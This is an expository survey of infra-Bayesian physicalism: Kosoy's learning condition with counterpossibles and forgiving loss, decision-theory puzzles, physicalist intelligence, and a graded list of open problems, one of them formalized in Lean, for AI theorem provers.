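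Formally, a hypothesis $\Theta$ is an ultradistribution on $\Gamma$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of such hypotheses. The physical prior $\xi$ assigns to each computational universe $y$ a belief $\xi(y)$ about the manifest facts $\alpha$. Together they give a joint belief about $y$ and $\alpha$, written $\Theta\ltimes\xi$. For this to be a valid physicalist belief, Kosoy requires three conditions:

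1. Every $\alpha$ that $\xi(y)$ allows contains $y$.
2. If $\theta$ is in $\xi(y)$, then the part of $\theta$ on sets $\alpha$ that contain $y'$ is in $\xi(y')$.
3. Take a member of $\Theta$ and combine it with a member of $\xi(y)$ for each $y$. If we move the weight with any $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, delete what falls outside $\alpha$ and then forget $\alpha$, the result is in $\Theta$.

The third condition limits how definite a hypothesis can be about a program that may not run. Suppose that under $\Theta$ a program certainly outputs 1, but under $\xi$ it runs with probability only 1/2. Changing the output to 0 removes the half of the weight where the program runs, so $\Theta$ must also contain a contribution with the remaining weight of 1/2 on output 0. Any hypothesis that breaks the condition has a unique smallest enlargement that satisfies it.

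### Simulator, Learner and Controller

The agent has three modules. The *Simulator* is a universal computer for thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The *Learner* chooses which computations the Simulator runs and reads the results. The *Controller* is another universal computer, connected to the agent's real sensors and actuators.

The agent operates in two phases. In the training phase, which lasts $\tau$ steps, the Learner sends a command to the Simulator at each step and receives a reply. The Learner also sends the Controller one symbol per step, and these symbols make up a program. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs this program and interacts with the outside world. Kosoy calls $\tau$ computational time, though it could be any parameter that controls how much computing power the agent has for training.

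If $I_S$ and $O_S$ are the Simulator's input and output symbols, $I_C$ is the set of symbols that the Learner can send to the Controller, and $A$ and $O$ are the real actions and observations, then the modules have these types:

$$D_S:\Gamma\times I_S^+\to O_S$$
$$D_L:\Gamma\times\mathbb{N}\times(I_S\times I_C\times O_S)^*\to\Delta_{\mathbb{Q}}(I_S\times I_C)$$
$$D_C:\Gamma\times I_C^*\times O^*\to A$$

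Each module is a program, so its output depends on the computational universe $y$. The Learner knows its own source code by quining, a standard technique for writing programs that can reproduce their own text. It also knows $\tau$, and its output is a probability distribution, with rational probabilities so that a program can compute it exactly. (The post's own type for $D_L$ leaves the messages to the Controller out of the history, but the later definitions include them.)

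A *policy* $\pi$ specifies the Learner's action after each history of a training phase. A *metapolicy* $\mu$ specifies a policy $\mu_\tau$ for each duration $\tau$.

### Consistent counterpossibles

To evaluate a policy, we need to know what would happen if the Learner followed it. The Learner is a fixed program, so at most one policy is mathematically possible. Kosoy therefore considers *counterpossibles*, which are computational universes in which the program may behave differently from how it really does. Let $C^\tau(\mu,\pi)$ be the set of all $y$ such that:

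- for every duration shorter than $\tau$, the Learner's program follows $\mu$;
- for duration $\tau$, the agent as a whole responds to every sequence of real observations as it would if the Learner followed $\pi$.

The second condition applies to the combined output of all three modules and doesn't require the Learner itself to follow $\pi$. As a result, two policies that always lead to the same real behavior get the same loss, however much computation each uses. This is how the proposal ignores side effects, such as the Simulator's heat or the suffering of someone it simulates. Ogren's suggestion that an agent might have to ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer has the same purpose.

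Kosoy gives two other reasons for treating the modules as a unit. The agent can learn only if it can trust the Simulator's reports, so it should be responsible only for copies of the Learner that are connected to a real Simulator. It should also be able to trust the Controller, since otherwise its actions and observations would lose their meaning.

Ignoring side effects could be dangerous if a computation inside the Simulator were a harmful agent. Kosoy replies that the Simulator has no access to outside observations during training, so nothing inside it is likely to learn how to attack real computers. This is less reassuring if the physical prior is good, because the simulations then resemble the real world, including its computers. In deployment, the loss does account for what the Controller's program does, and the agent could be able to modify itself to be safer.

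### Forgiving small probabilities

Learners often need to randomize, because Murphy could otherwise make a program behave unusually on exactly the inputs that the Learner tests. But random tests are sometimes misleading. Suppose each copy of the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being misled, and the universe runs ten million copies. The probability that at least one copy is misled is 99.995%. If the loss is 1 whenever any copy is misled, the policy's expected loss is almost 1, even though the policy works for almost every copy.

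Kosoy's remedy is to give a policy credit for being close to a better one. The distance $d(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ between two policies is the total variation distance between the training histories they produce, for whichever behavior of the Simulator makes it largest. For a belief $\Psi$ about $y$ and $\alpha$, let $\Psi(f)$ be the greatest expectation of $f$, as before. The forgiving loss of the metapolicy $\mu$ at duration $\tau$ is

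$$\Psi(f\,\|\,\mu,\tau)=\min_{\pi}\Big(\Psi\big(f\cdot\chi_{C^\tau(\mu,\pi)}\big)+d(\pi,\mu_\tau)\Big),$$

where $\chi_C$ is 1 for computational universes in $C$ and 0 for all others. Taking $\pi=\mu_\tau$ gives the ordinary loss, so the forgiving loss is never greater than that. If some policy at distance 0.001 has a loss of 0, the forgiving loss is at most 0.001.

### The learning condition

Let $\ell_\tau(\alpha)$ be a loss between 0 and 1 and let $\Psi=\Theta\ltimes\xi$. A metapolicy $\mu^*$ learns the class $\mathcal{H}$ if every $\Theta$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

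$$\sum_{\tau<N}\Psi(\ell_\tau\,\|\,\mu^*,\tau)\ \le\ \sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi}\Psi\big(\ell_\tau\cdot\chi_{C^\tau(\mu^*,\pi)}\big)+\Psi\big(\chi_{E^\tau(\mu^*)}\big)\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big)$$

for some bound $\varepsilon(\Theta,N)$ that tends to 0 as $N$ grows.

The left side is the agent's total forgiving loss over all training durations below $N$. The minimum over $\pi$ on the right is the lowest loss that any policy could achieve at duration $\tau$ if $\Theta$ is true. The difference between the two sides is the closest thing so far to a definition of physicalist regret. It is nonnegative at every $\tau$, because the forgiving loss adds a distance to one of the losses that the minimum is taken over. The agent therefore can't make up for doing badly at one duration by doing well at another.

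The benchmark changes the policy at duration $\tau$ only, and keeps $\mu^*$ for shorter durations. This matters if, for example, a predictor has already run a version of the agent with a shorter training phase. The agent isn't penalized for what that version did, so there are no traps in computational time.

An actual agent would usually go through training once, with a single value of $\tau$, but the condition concerns the average regret over all durations below $N$. An agent could have a regret of 1 whenever $\tau$ is a power of ten and still satisfy the condition.

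The remaining factor contains $E^\tau(\mu^*)$, which stands for the event that the universe runs the agent:

$$E^\tau(\mu)=\{\alpha : C^\tau(\mu,\pi)\cap\alpha=\emptyset\ \text{for some}\ \pi\}.$$

If the manifest facts rule out some policy, something in the physical world must depend on what the agent does. Suppose the prior gives the agent only a 1% chance of existing. Its choices can then change the expected loss by at most 0.01, so even an agent that always did as badly as possible would have a regret of at most 0.01. The factor shrinks the allowed regret in proportion, so the agent has to do well given that it exists. The loss depends on $\alpha$ and not on $y$ because otherwise the choice of policy could matter even in a universe without the agent.

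Two details of the posted formulas seem to need repair. First, the post has $\xi_*\Theta$ where the condition above has $\Psi$, but $\xi_*\Theta$ is a belief about $\alpha$ alone, and whether $y$ is in $C^\tau(\mu,\pi)$ depends on $y$. Second, Kosoy describes $E^\tau(\mu)$ as the event that some copy of the agent has followed $\mu$ so far, but the formula also includes any $\alpha$ that shows the agent departing from $\mu$ at a shorter duration, since such an $\alpha$ rules out every $\pi$. To exclude these cases, we could require $\alpha$ to be compatible with at least one policy.

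### Sampling a program

The simplest examples involve estimating an average. Suppose a program $P$ takes a number from 1 to a billion, simulates a plan with that number as the random seed, and outputs 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it works. The Controller has to accept or reject the plan. The loss is 1 if it accepts a plan that fails on most seeds or rejects one that works on most seeds, and 0 otherwise. The two hypotheses are that the plan fails on at most 40% of seeds and that it fails on at least 60%, and neither specifies which seeds.

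We also assume that the Simulator correctly runs $P$ on one seed per step, and that the universe contains one copy of the agent. Finally, the universe runs $P$ on every seed whatever the agent does, so the hypotheses can be definite about its outputs. (For the loss to depend on the decision, accepting and rejecting must also lead the universe to run different programs.)

A Learner that always tests seeds 1 to 1,000 cannot learn this class. Under the first hypothesis, the plan might fail on exactly those seeds and work on all others, and the Learner would then reject a very good plan. Any fixed list would need about 800 million seeds to be safe.

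Suppose the Learner tests $\tau$ randomly chosen seeds and goes with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, the Learner is wrong with probability at most $e^{-0.02\tau}$, which is about 0.00005 for 500 seeds. Over all $\tau$, these probabilities sum to less than 51. The best policy for each hypothesis has a loss of 0, so the learning condition holds with $\varepsilon(\Theta,N)=51/N$.

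The forgiving loss matters only if there are many copies. Suppose there are so many that anything with a positive probability happens to at least one of them, and that the loss is 1 if any copy decides wrongly. Then random sampling has an ordinary loss of 1, even for large $\tau$.

Whether forgiveness helps depends on how much the hypotheses specify. First suppose every possible $P$ that fits one of the two descriptions has its own hypothesis. For a given hypothesis, consider a policy that samples as the Learner does but makes the right decision whenever all the results match that hypothesis. This policy is never wrong if the hypothesis is true. It differs from the Learner's policy only if the sample is misleading, so their distance is at most $e^{-0.02\tau}$. The forgiving loss is therefore tiny, and the condition holds with the same $\varepsilon$ as before.

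But for the original two hypotheses, the condition fails for a very long time. The first hypothesis allows the plan to fail on any 400 million seeds, so no sample can rule that hypothesis out until the Learner can test more seeds than that. A policy that is never wrong under this hypothesis must therefore accept the plan whatever the sample shows. If the Simulator reported only failures, the Learner would certainly reject the plan and this policy would certainly accept it, so their distance is 1, and so is the forgiving loss. This happens because the nearby policy is chosen before the worst case in the formula, so a single policy has to work for every $P$ that the hypothesis allows. Letting the policy depend on $P$ would fix this example, but would also change the definition.

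### What the proposal leaves open

The example assumed that the Simulator is accurate and fast. More generally, Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any computation, and that any given computation that halts will run quickly once $\tau$ is large enough, but deliberately does not spell these assumptions out. The definitions do not guarantee them. In a computational universe $y$, the output of $P$ on seed 5 and the Simulator's report of it are separate facts that could disagree. The assumptions could be stated as restrictions on the Simulator's program, on $\Gamma$ or on the hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$.

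The form of $\varepsilon(\Theta,N)$ is also open. Kosoy expects it to depend on the hypothesis's description length and on how much computation the hypothesis implies is needed to test it. For example, suppose a hypothesis concerns the output of a program that never halts. If the hypothesis sets a time limit for the program to finish, the Learner can wait until then and reject it. If it sets no limit, waiting never refutes it, and Kosoy treats the time needed to learn it as infinite. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt.

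Most importantly, Kosoy has not proved that any interesting class satisfies the condition. The sampling example has two hypotheses, a perfect Simulator, and only one decision. A more substantial result might show that one metapolicy satisfies the condition for every hypothesis in a countable class about programs of different running times. In the Cartesian theory, a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. It would be useful to know whether the same is true here, where the policies at shorter durations are part of the benchmark.

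### Predictors that read probabilities

The forgiving loss can be misleading if someone else reacts to small differences in the agent's probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, suppose Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent is certain to take that box alone. An agent that takes only the opaque box with probability 0.999 always finds it empty. But its policy is at distance 0.001 from one that gets the million, so its forgiving loss is close to the best possible.

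Kosoy suspects that this kind of problem disappears if Omega's policy is *Lipschitz* in the agent's, meaning that for some constant $K$, changing the agent's policy by a distance $\delta$ changes Omega's probabilities by at most $K\delta$. For example, $K=1$ works if Omega fills the box with the same probability that the agent takes only that box. Kosoy conjectures that if such a problem repeats often enough, the agent's behavior converges to the optimum of *functional decision theory*. This theory recommends the policy that would have the best results if every instance of the agent's program followed it, including those inside predictors.

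For a single decision with known payoffs, we can see why the Lipschitz condition helps. Suppose the agent's forgiving loss exceeds the optimum by $r$. The nearby policy that achieves it is then at most $r$ away. Switching from that policy to the agent's own changes the agent's actions and Omega's response, which together raise the loss by at most $1+K$ times the distance. The agent's real loss is therefore at most $(1+K)r$ above the optimum. The conjecture is harder to prove because the agent also has to learn, and its counterfactuals come from a worst case over computational universes.

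Kosoy has a theorem of this kind for a simpler setting without learning or physicalism, where the agent also evaluates a policy by keeping only the part of its belief that is consistent with that policy. A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ such that every non-optimal policy can lead to a situation where it acts differently from $\pi^*$. For a stable problem, this decision rule agrees with functional decision theory once the problem repeats enough times. Newcomb's problem with a transparent first box is not stable, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the first one full never sees it full, and so never acts differently from an agent that would take only the first. The problem becomes stable if Omega sometimes fills the box anyway.

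Learning can also make an agent abandon decisions it would have planned in advance. Suppose we replace the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π, which the agent can't compute at first. Before knowing the digit, the agent would want to be one that pays. If the problem uses the same digit at every $\tau$, the Learner eventually works it out, and the agent refuses to pay if the digit is one for which Omega asks for money. According to Kosoy, the agent does pay if each round uses a new digit, for a suitable definition of "new". Kosoy leaves the exact conditions for future research.

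### Physicalist intelligence

There is also a way to evaluate a physicalist agent without defining learning. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* scores a program $G$ by how rarely a random policy would do as well. Let $G^*$ be the policy that $G$ actually follows and let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over policies. Let $L_G(\pi)$ be the physicalist loss of policy $\pi$ under the agent's prior, using the fair definition of counterfactuals. The *physicalist intelligence* of $G$ is

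$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\rho}\big[L_G(\pi)\le L_G(G^*)\big].$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $G$, then $g(G)=10$. The loss has a subscript because it depends on the agent's source code, both through the fair definition and, for a selfish agent, through the loss function. Kosoy notes that the agent doesn't need to know its own code to have a score, as long as whoever calculates the score knows it. This would let us apply the measure to humans.

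With a finite horizon, $g$ has an upper limit. For example, an agent that makes five decisions, with two actions and two possible observations between decisions, can face 31 sequences of observations, so it has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies that differ in practice. If $\rho$ makes them equally likely, $g$ cannot exceed 31, because a random policy always has at least a $2^{-31}$ chance of being the best.

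Kosoy and Appel expect that with an infinite horizon, there are agents with arbitrarily high scores, and they sketch an argument. For any $\varepsilon>0$, we write a program that first obtains its own source code by quining, so that it can calculate $L_G$. It then searches by brute force for a policy whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, and follows that policy. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, few random policies should do as well.

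To make this a proof, we would first need the infinite version of the theory, including a bridge transform for infinitely many programs. The search must also be able to check a policy in finite time, so the loss and the prior must be computable to any desired accuracy. Events in the distant future must matter little enough for the program to ignore them.

Some problems are too easy for any agent to get a high score. If always pressing the left button is optimal and $\rho$ gives that policy a probability of 1/1,000, no agent can score more than about 10. The theorem therefore also needs assumptions on the loss, the prior and $\rho$ that make exactly optimal policies very unlikely. These assumptions must hold across many programs at once, because a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a different program and therefore a different $L_G$.

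No agent can have an infinite score if $\rho$ gives every computable policy a positive probability, because the agent's own policy is one of them. AIXI has no source code, so $g$ isn't defined for it. We could try to extend the definition, but the agent would then have to be optimal for a loss that depends on the agent itself, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious reason for such an agent to exist. Even for computable agents, this self-reference can have more than one solution. Two programs may each follow a nearly optimal policy by their own standard and still behave differently. Kosoy thinks this might be useful, because in some problems where one solution does worse than an ordinary causal reasoner, another might do as well as the causal reasoner.

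## Which of these problems could a theorem prover attempt today?

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and have solved some long-standing open problems. They can also write proofs that a program such as Lean can check. But a prover needs a precise mathematical statement, and many of the open problems in infra-Bayesianism don't have one yet.

### A test

Call a problem *specified* if it passes four checks:

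1. Every object in it has a definition.
2. The quantifiers are in a definite order.
3. We would recognize a counterexample if we found one.
4. No trivial construction settles it.

The order of the quantifiers can decide whether a claim is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies linear classes of hypotheses for repeated decisions. Each hypothesis is a vector of $Z$ numbers, and the credal set for an action contains the distributions that satisfy $W$ equations, which are linear in both the distribution and the vector. For example, an equation can fix the probability of one event given another. For each class there is a constant $C$ such that regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. But no single $C$ works for every class, even with $Z=2$. In Kosoy's counterexample, the hypotheses and the actions are directions in the plane. The agent does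 well only if its direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the hidden one, and a miss reveals little about the hidden direction. If the required precision is about $T^{-3/2}$, regret is proportional to $T$.

A problem is *one definition short* if everything in it is clear except one concept we can name. It is *definitional* if the problem is to find the right definitions.

A problem can be called a conjecture without being precise enough for a theorem prover to attempt. For example, Kosoy has conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds converge to one type, and her best guess is that they become physicalist agents. But nobody has defined the space of minds or what it means to converge in it.

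### Problems that are ready

Appel and Kosoy state only one open question outright, and it is about robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Over $T$ episodes, their algorithm has a regret of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, so they ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a regret of at most $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $A$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

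The hypotheses are defined exactly, as all the *1-bounded* processes, in which nature has a strategy that keeps the expected reward for the rest of the episode at 1 or less, whatever the agent does. A polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret already exists for two-player zero-sum games, but it requires observing the opponent's actions. Here the opponent is nature, and the agent can't observe which distribution nature picked.

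We still need a convention for how a computer reads real-valued rewards, such as rounding them to a given number of bits. We need to be even more careful with the quantifiers, because if the polynomial may be different for each choice of $H$, $S$ and $A$, the answer is trivially yes. The agent can run Exp3 with one arm for every deterministic policy. The number of policies may be very large, but it doesn't depend on $T$, so the running time is still polynomial in $T$ and the regret is still of order $\sqrt T$. The problem should therefore ask for one algorithm and one polynomial that work for all $H$, $S$ and $A$. A negative answer would probably have to assume something like P ≠ NP, so we should also tell the prover which assumptions it may use.

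Kosoy lists several open questions about linear classes, and later work has answered some of them. Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence of regret on the number of parameters from $Z^2$ to $Z$, which matches the best possible bound for ordinary linear bandits. They also point out that an agent that doesn't know $T$ can restart the algorithm with a doubled horizon each time the current horizon ends. Their proof also gives a high-probability bound, because it bounds the regret whenever the estimator's guarantees hold, and random variation in the actual rewards adds only a term of order $\sqrt T$.

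Appel and Kosoy's regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt W$, but nobody has shown that regret must depend on $W$ at all. Kosoy did prove that any such bound must grow at least linearly with $Z$ and must also depend on two numbers that describe the geometry of the credal sets. It is still open whether one polynomial in $Z$ and these two numbers, times $\sqrt T$ and logarithmic factors, bounds the regret for every linear class. A counterexample would be a family of classes in which $W$ grows, $Z$ and the two numbers stay bounded, and regret eventually exceeds any such bound.

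### One problem written out

Another specified problem is the earlier question about learning without an estimator. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that the class contains every mixture of its members. If the decision-estimation coefficient shrinks like a power of $\varepsilon$, and blind guessing isn't too hopeless, is the class learnable at a power-law rate? For countably many actions, the question looks roughly like this in Lean, using its library Mathlib:

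```lean
import Mathlib
open scoped Pointwise
noncomputable section

variable {A O : Type} [Fintype O]

abbrev Model (A O : Type) := A → Set (O → ℝ)

def Credal (K : Set (O → ℝ)) : Prop :=
  K.Nonempty ∧ IsClosed K ∧ Convex ℝ K ∧ K ⊆ stdSimplex ℝ O

-- average of g over actions drawn from p
def mean (p : PMF A) (g : A → ℝ) : ℝ := ∑' a, (p a).toReal * g a

-- worst-case expected reward of an action, and the maximin value
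def worst (r : A → O → ℝ) (M : Model A O) (a : A) : ℝ :=
  sInf ((fun μ : O → ℝ => ∑ o, μ o * r a o) '' M a)
def V (r : A → O → ℝ) (M : Model A O) : ℝ := ⨆ a, worst r M a

-- squared Hellinger distance from a distribution to a credal set
def hell (μ : O → ℝ) (K : Set (O → ℝ)) : ℝ :=
  sInf ((fun ν : O → ℝ => 1 - ∑ o, Real.sqrt (μ o * ν o)) '' K)

-- expected total reward over the next n rounds
def total (r : A → O → ℝ) (π : List (A × O) → PMF A)
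    (θ : List (A × O) → A → O → ℝ) : ℕ → List (A × O) → ℝ
  | 0, _ => 0
  | n + 1, h => mean (π h) fun a =>
      ∑ o, θ h a o * (r a o + total r π θ n ((a, o) :: h))

def Learnable (r : A → O → ℝ) (H : Set (Model A O)) : Prop :=
  ∃ q < (1 : ℝ), ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ T : ℕ, 0 < T →
    ∃ π : List (A × O) → PMF A, ∀ M ∈ H,
    ∀ θ : List (A × O) → A → O → ℝ, (∀ h a, θ h a ∈ M a) →
      (T : ℝ) * V r M - total r π θ T [] ≤ C * (T : ℝ) ^ q

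-- the fuzzy coefficient is at most C * ε ^ k
def SmallDec (r : A → O → ℝ) (H : Set (Model A O)) : Prop :=
  ∃ k > (0 : ℝ), ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ ε ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1,
    ∀ B : A → O → ℝ, (∀ a, B a ∈ stdSimplex ℝ O) →
    ∃ p : PMF A, ∀ w : Model A O →₀ ℝ,
      (∀ M, 0 ≤ w M) → (∀ M ∈ w.support, M ∈ H) →
      w.sum (fun _ x => x) ≤ 1 →
      w.sum (fun M x => x * mean p (fun a => hell (B a) (M a))) ≤ ε ^ 2 →
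      w.sum (fun M x =>
        x * (V r M - mean p (fun a => ∑ o, B a o * r a o))) ≤ C * ε ^ k

-- a blind guess is good with probability at least exp(-C * α ^ (-c))
def Guessable (r : A → O → ℝ) (H : Set (Model A O)) : Prop :=
  ∃ c C : ℝ, ∀ α ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1, ∃ p : PMF A, ∀ M ∈ H,
    Real.exp (-(C * α ^ (-c))) ≤
      mean p (Set.indicator {a | V r M - worst r M a ≤ α} 1)

theorem question [Countable A] (r : A → O → ℝ)
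    (hr : ∀ a o, r a o ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1) (H : Set (Model A O))
    (credal : ∀ M ∈ H, ∀ a, Credal (M a))
    (mix : ∀ M ∈ H, ∀ N ∈ H, ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1,
      (fun a => t • M a + (1 - t) • N a) ∈ H) :
    SmallDec r H → Guessable r H → Learnable r H := sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. To answer no to the question, the prover would have to prove that some class meets all the conditions but is not learnable.

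A small mistake in a formal definition can change the answer. In `Learnable`, the policy `π` is quantified before the hypothesis `M`. If we swap the two quantifiers, every class is learnable, as with the earlier definition for a single long life, and the theorem is trivially true.

The theorem is false without the condition `mix`. For every $m$, suppose there are $2^m$ boxes, one of which holds a prize worth $1/m$. A hidden string of $2^m$ bits determines which one, through a randomly chosen function that the agent knows. The agent can open a box or ask whether a set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It chooses the set, which can include binary digits of $m$ as well as bits of the string. Any two hypotheses disagree on half of these questions, so the coefficient is small for the same reason as in the earlier example with boxes and questions. A blind guess finds the prize with probability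 $2^{-m}$, which is high enough for `Guessable`. But the agent learns almost nothing about the right box from the answers until it knows a large share of the bits. After about $2^m/8$ rounds it has probably still not found the prize, and its regret is of order $T/\log T$, which grows faster than $T^a$ for any $a < 1$.

Adding all mixtures to the class removes this counterexample. The class then contains hypotheses under which the prize is in a known box but the answers are coin flips, and the coefficient is no longer small.

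Mathlib's conventions can hide errors too. It defines the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers as 0, so without the condition `hr`, the maximin value could be 0 only because of this convention.

### Problems that lack a definition

Two problems that *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lists as "more or less formalized" each lack one definition. One is to prove that physicalist intelligence has no upper limit. An agent's score depends on how rarely a policy drawn from a distribution $\rho$ does as well as the agent. If we can choose $\rho$ to suit the agent, we can put all the probability on a worse policy, and the score is infinite. If we ask for high scores under every loss function, the claim is false, because all policies tie under a constant loss and every agent scores 0. The interesting claim lies between these extremes, and we can't state it without an infinite-horizon version of the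 theory.

The other problem is to extend the translation theorem to "certain" pseudocausal laws. The extension is trivial if the class includes only causal laws. Newcomb's problem with a transparent box is a counterexample if the class includes all pseudocausal laws, so someone has to define a class between the two.

Whether two physicalist agents must agree on which computations the universe runs is a definitional problem. A fact that a hypothesis assumes always counts as manifest under that hypothesis, which makes manifest facts look subjective. Kosoy and Appel see a possible way around this. When an agent learns a fact, the state of its memory, which is part of the universe, comes to depend on that fact. A second agent that knows the first is rational should then accept that the fact is manifest. Such agreement would matter for AI alignment, because without it an AI and its user could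 share a loss function and still assign different losses to the same world.

To get a theorem from this, we would have to define what it means for one agent to know that another is rational, and for the two to agree when they describe physics differently. The easy versions aren't useful. Agents with the same hypothesis agree trivially, and agents that assume different mathematical facts can disagree, as in the earlier example of the lamp that lights up when two programs' outputs differ.

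*Infra-Bayesian Logic* shows how hard it can be to find a definition. Its goal is a formal language in which the length of a hypothesis's description could measure how simple it is. In this language, "and" is the intersection of two ultracontributions and "or" is their convex hull. A basic version works for finite sets. The full version also has statements about beliefs. Because even a two-element set has infinitely many ultracontributions, this version needs infinite spaces and a rule for which maps between them are allowed.

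Allowing only continuous maps would exclude intersection, which is not continuous. Suppose one belief is that a pointer is certainly at 0 and another that it is certainly at $1/n$. Their intersection contains only the zero contribution for every $n$, but in the limit the two beliefs are the same, so their intersection is that shared belief. If we allow discontinuous maps, pulling a belief back through two maps in turn can give a different result from pulling it back through their composite. A modified kind of ultracontribution makes intersection continuous, but intersection can still increase distances, and allowing all maps that do so brings back the problem with composites. The article leaves open whether these failures are technical or signs of a deeper problem. It lists requirements for a solution, but it is unclear how to state the one about evaluating predicates, so a prover could satisfy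 the written list without solving the intended problem.

### What became of the 2021 list

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lists 13 research directions in three groups. Two now have solutions, both from the group that Kosoy and Appel did not necessarily know how to approach. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* avoids the monotonicity principle by using the conservative bridge transform. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* addresses quantum mechanics, and its main step was to represent a quantum state by a credal set. In both cases the hard part was finding the right definition. The same group also contains agreement between agents, which is still open, and alignment protocols, for which Kosoy has since proposed Physicalist Superimitation.

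The four "more or less formalized" directions are infinite spaces, a version of Solomonoff's prior, unbounded intelligence, and pseudocausal laws. None is finished. For infinite spaces, there are profinite field spaces, but no published bridge transform uses them. The search for a version of Solomonoff's prior has produced sketches, but it was an odd fit for a group called "more or less formalized" because the task is to find a definition.

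In the middle group, there is now a detailed proposal for regret bounds but no theorem. Another direction was to allow for uncertainty about the loss function and the agent's source code. Kosoy later concluded that allowing for uncertainty about the source code may be unnecessary, because someone who doesn't know their own code can still follow the theory's advice by running a procedure that obtains *its* own code by quining. There seems to be no published progress on uncertain loss functions, on theories that involve chance, or on simplicity priors for agents with limited computing power. The last direction was to find physicalist counterparts of Markov decision processes, which would serve as standard examples for testing the theory. Kosoy and Appel suggested Markov chains whose transition probabilities depend on the outputs of programs, but nobody appears to have studied these.

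Some of these problems may be open only because few people have tried them. In the year after the 2021 paper, Kosoy worked mostly on regret bounds for bandits. Kosoy later applied for money to hire a third researcher, describing a team of two, but the application raised nothing.

### The problems sorted

| Problem | Grade | What is missing | What an answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret for robust Markov decision processes | Specified | Only a convention for real-valued rewards | Whether computing time limits robust learning more than data does |
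| Regret bound for linear classes that doesn't depend on $W$ | Specified | Nothing | Whether extra equations make a class harder to learn |
| Best regret is $T^{1-k/2}$ when the coefficient is of order $\varepsilon^k$ and a good estimator exists | Specified | Nothing | Whether the fuzzy coefficient is the right measure of difficulty |
| Learnability without an estimator, for classes with all mixtures | Specified | Nothing | Whether two numbers decide power-law learnability |
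| Liberal bridge transform is the only admissible operation with its known properties and the overlap rule | Specified | Nothing | Whether the definition has a rival |
| The three unchecked properties of the conservative transform | Specified | Nothing | How much of the 2021 theory carries over |
| Expected losses converge as we add quantum measurements, under the conservative transform | Specified | Nothing | Whether the quantum results extend to non-monotone losses |
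| Criterion for learnability without resets | One definition short | What counts as a criterion, since the definition of learnability is one | Exactly when learning is possible in a single life |
| Regret bound without resets that depends on a class's complexity, not on its number of hypotheses | One definition short | The measure of complexity | Whether large but regular classes are quick to learn |
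| Efficient algorithms for robust decisions in general | One definition short | A class that excludes the known NP-hard cases | Which rich hypotheses an agent can use in practice |
| Other learnable ways to handle ambiguity | One definition short | The exact set of rules to consider | Whether learning forces worst-case reasoning |
| An agent can't learn that a program is not running | One definition short | Physicalist regret | How much of the monotonicity principle survives |
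| Bridge transform for infinitely many programs | One definition short | Which sets $\alpha$ to allow | Whether the finite theorems extend |
| Exact Born rule for agents with many actions | One definition short | Which sequence of agents to consider | Whether the mismatch is an artifact of small examples |
| Consistent expectations despite quantum interference | One definition short | Consistency for agents in general | Whether observers share one quantum world |
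| Translation theorem for pseudocausal laws | One definition short | The class of laws | When simulated copies distort an agent's choices |
| Equivalence of the two proposed simplicity priors | One definition short | A measure of "roughly equivalent" | Whether the theory needs physical states |
| Unbounded physicalist intelligence | One definition short | The infinite-horizon theory | Whether the score can rank very capable agents |
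| A rich class that meets the 2025 learning condition | One definition short | Assumptions about the Simulator | Whether physicalist agents can learn mathematics |
| Convergence to functional decision theory | One definition short | How the problem repeats, and what makes a coin "new" | When learning preserves decisions made in advance |
| Guarantee that an agent stops touching the hot stove | Definitional | A natural condition stronger than low regret | Whether good luck can cancel what an agent has learned |
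| Loss functions for theories with chance | Definitional | When a random history counts as run | Whether an agent can value things in a chancy world |
| Uncertainty about the loss function | Definitional | Where the unknown loss belongs in a hypothesis | Whether an AI could learn its user's values within the theory |
| Axioms for the bridge transform | Definitional | Which properties to require | Which transform to use |
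| No bridge rules in a world of particles | Definitional | A theory of origin | Whether physicalism really shortens hypotheses |
| Faster learning and resistance to simulators | Definitional | Physicalist regret and a model of the attack | Whether physicalism has its intended benefits |
| Agreement on which computations run | Definitional | Agreement and mutual knowledge | Whether manifest facts are objective |
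| Higher-order infra-Bayesian logic | Definitional | The spaces and the maps between them | Whether logic can measure the simplicity of hypotheses |

### Provers and definitions

Nobody appears to have formalized infra-Bayesianism in a proof assistant or published an attempt on its open problems with an AI prover. The finite bridge transform would be a good place to start formalizing, because its definition uses only finite sets and convex sets of vectors, and there are written proofs to translate. The three unchecked properties of the conservative transform are natural first targets for a prover. If one of them fails, a counterexample may need only a few programs and physical states.

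When a problem is fully defined but hard to prove, a prover can keep searching, because Lean can check each attempt. If the problem still needs a definition, Lean can't check whether a proposed one captures the right concept. It verifies only that a theorem follows from the definitions we supply, so it will also accept a theorem about the wrong concept.

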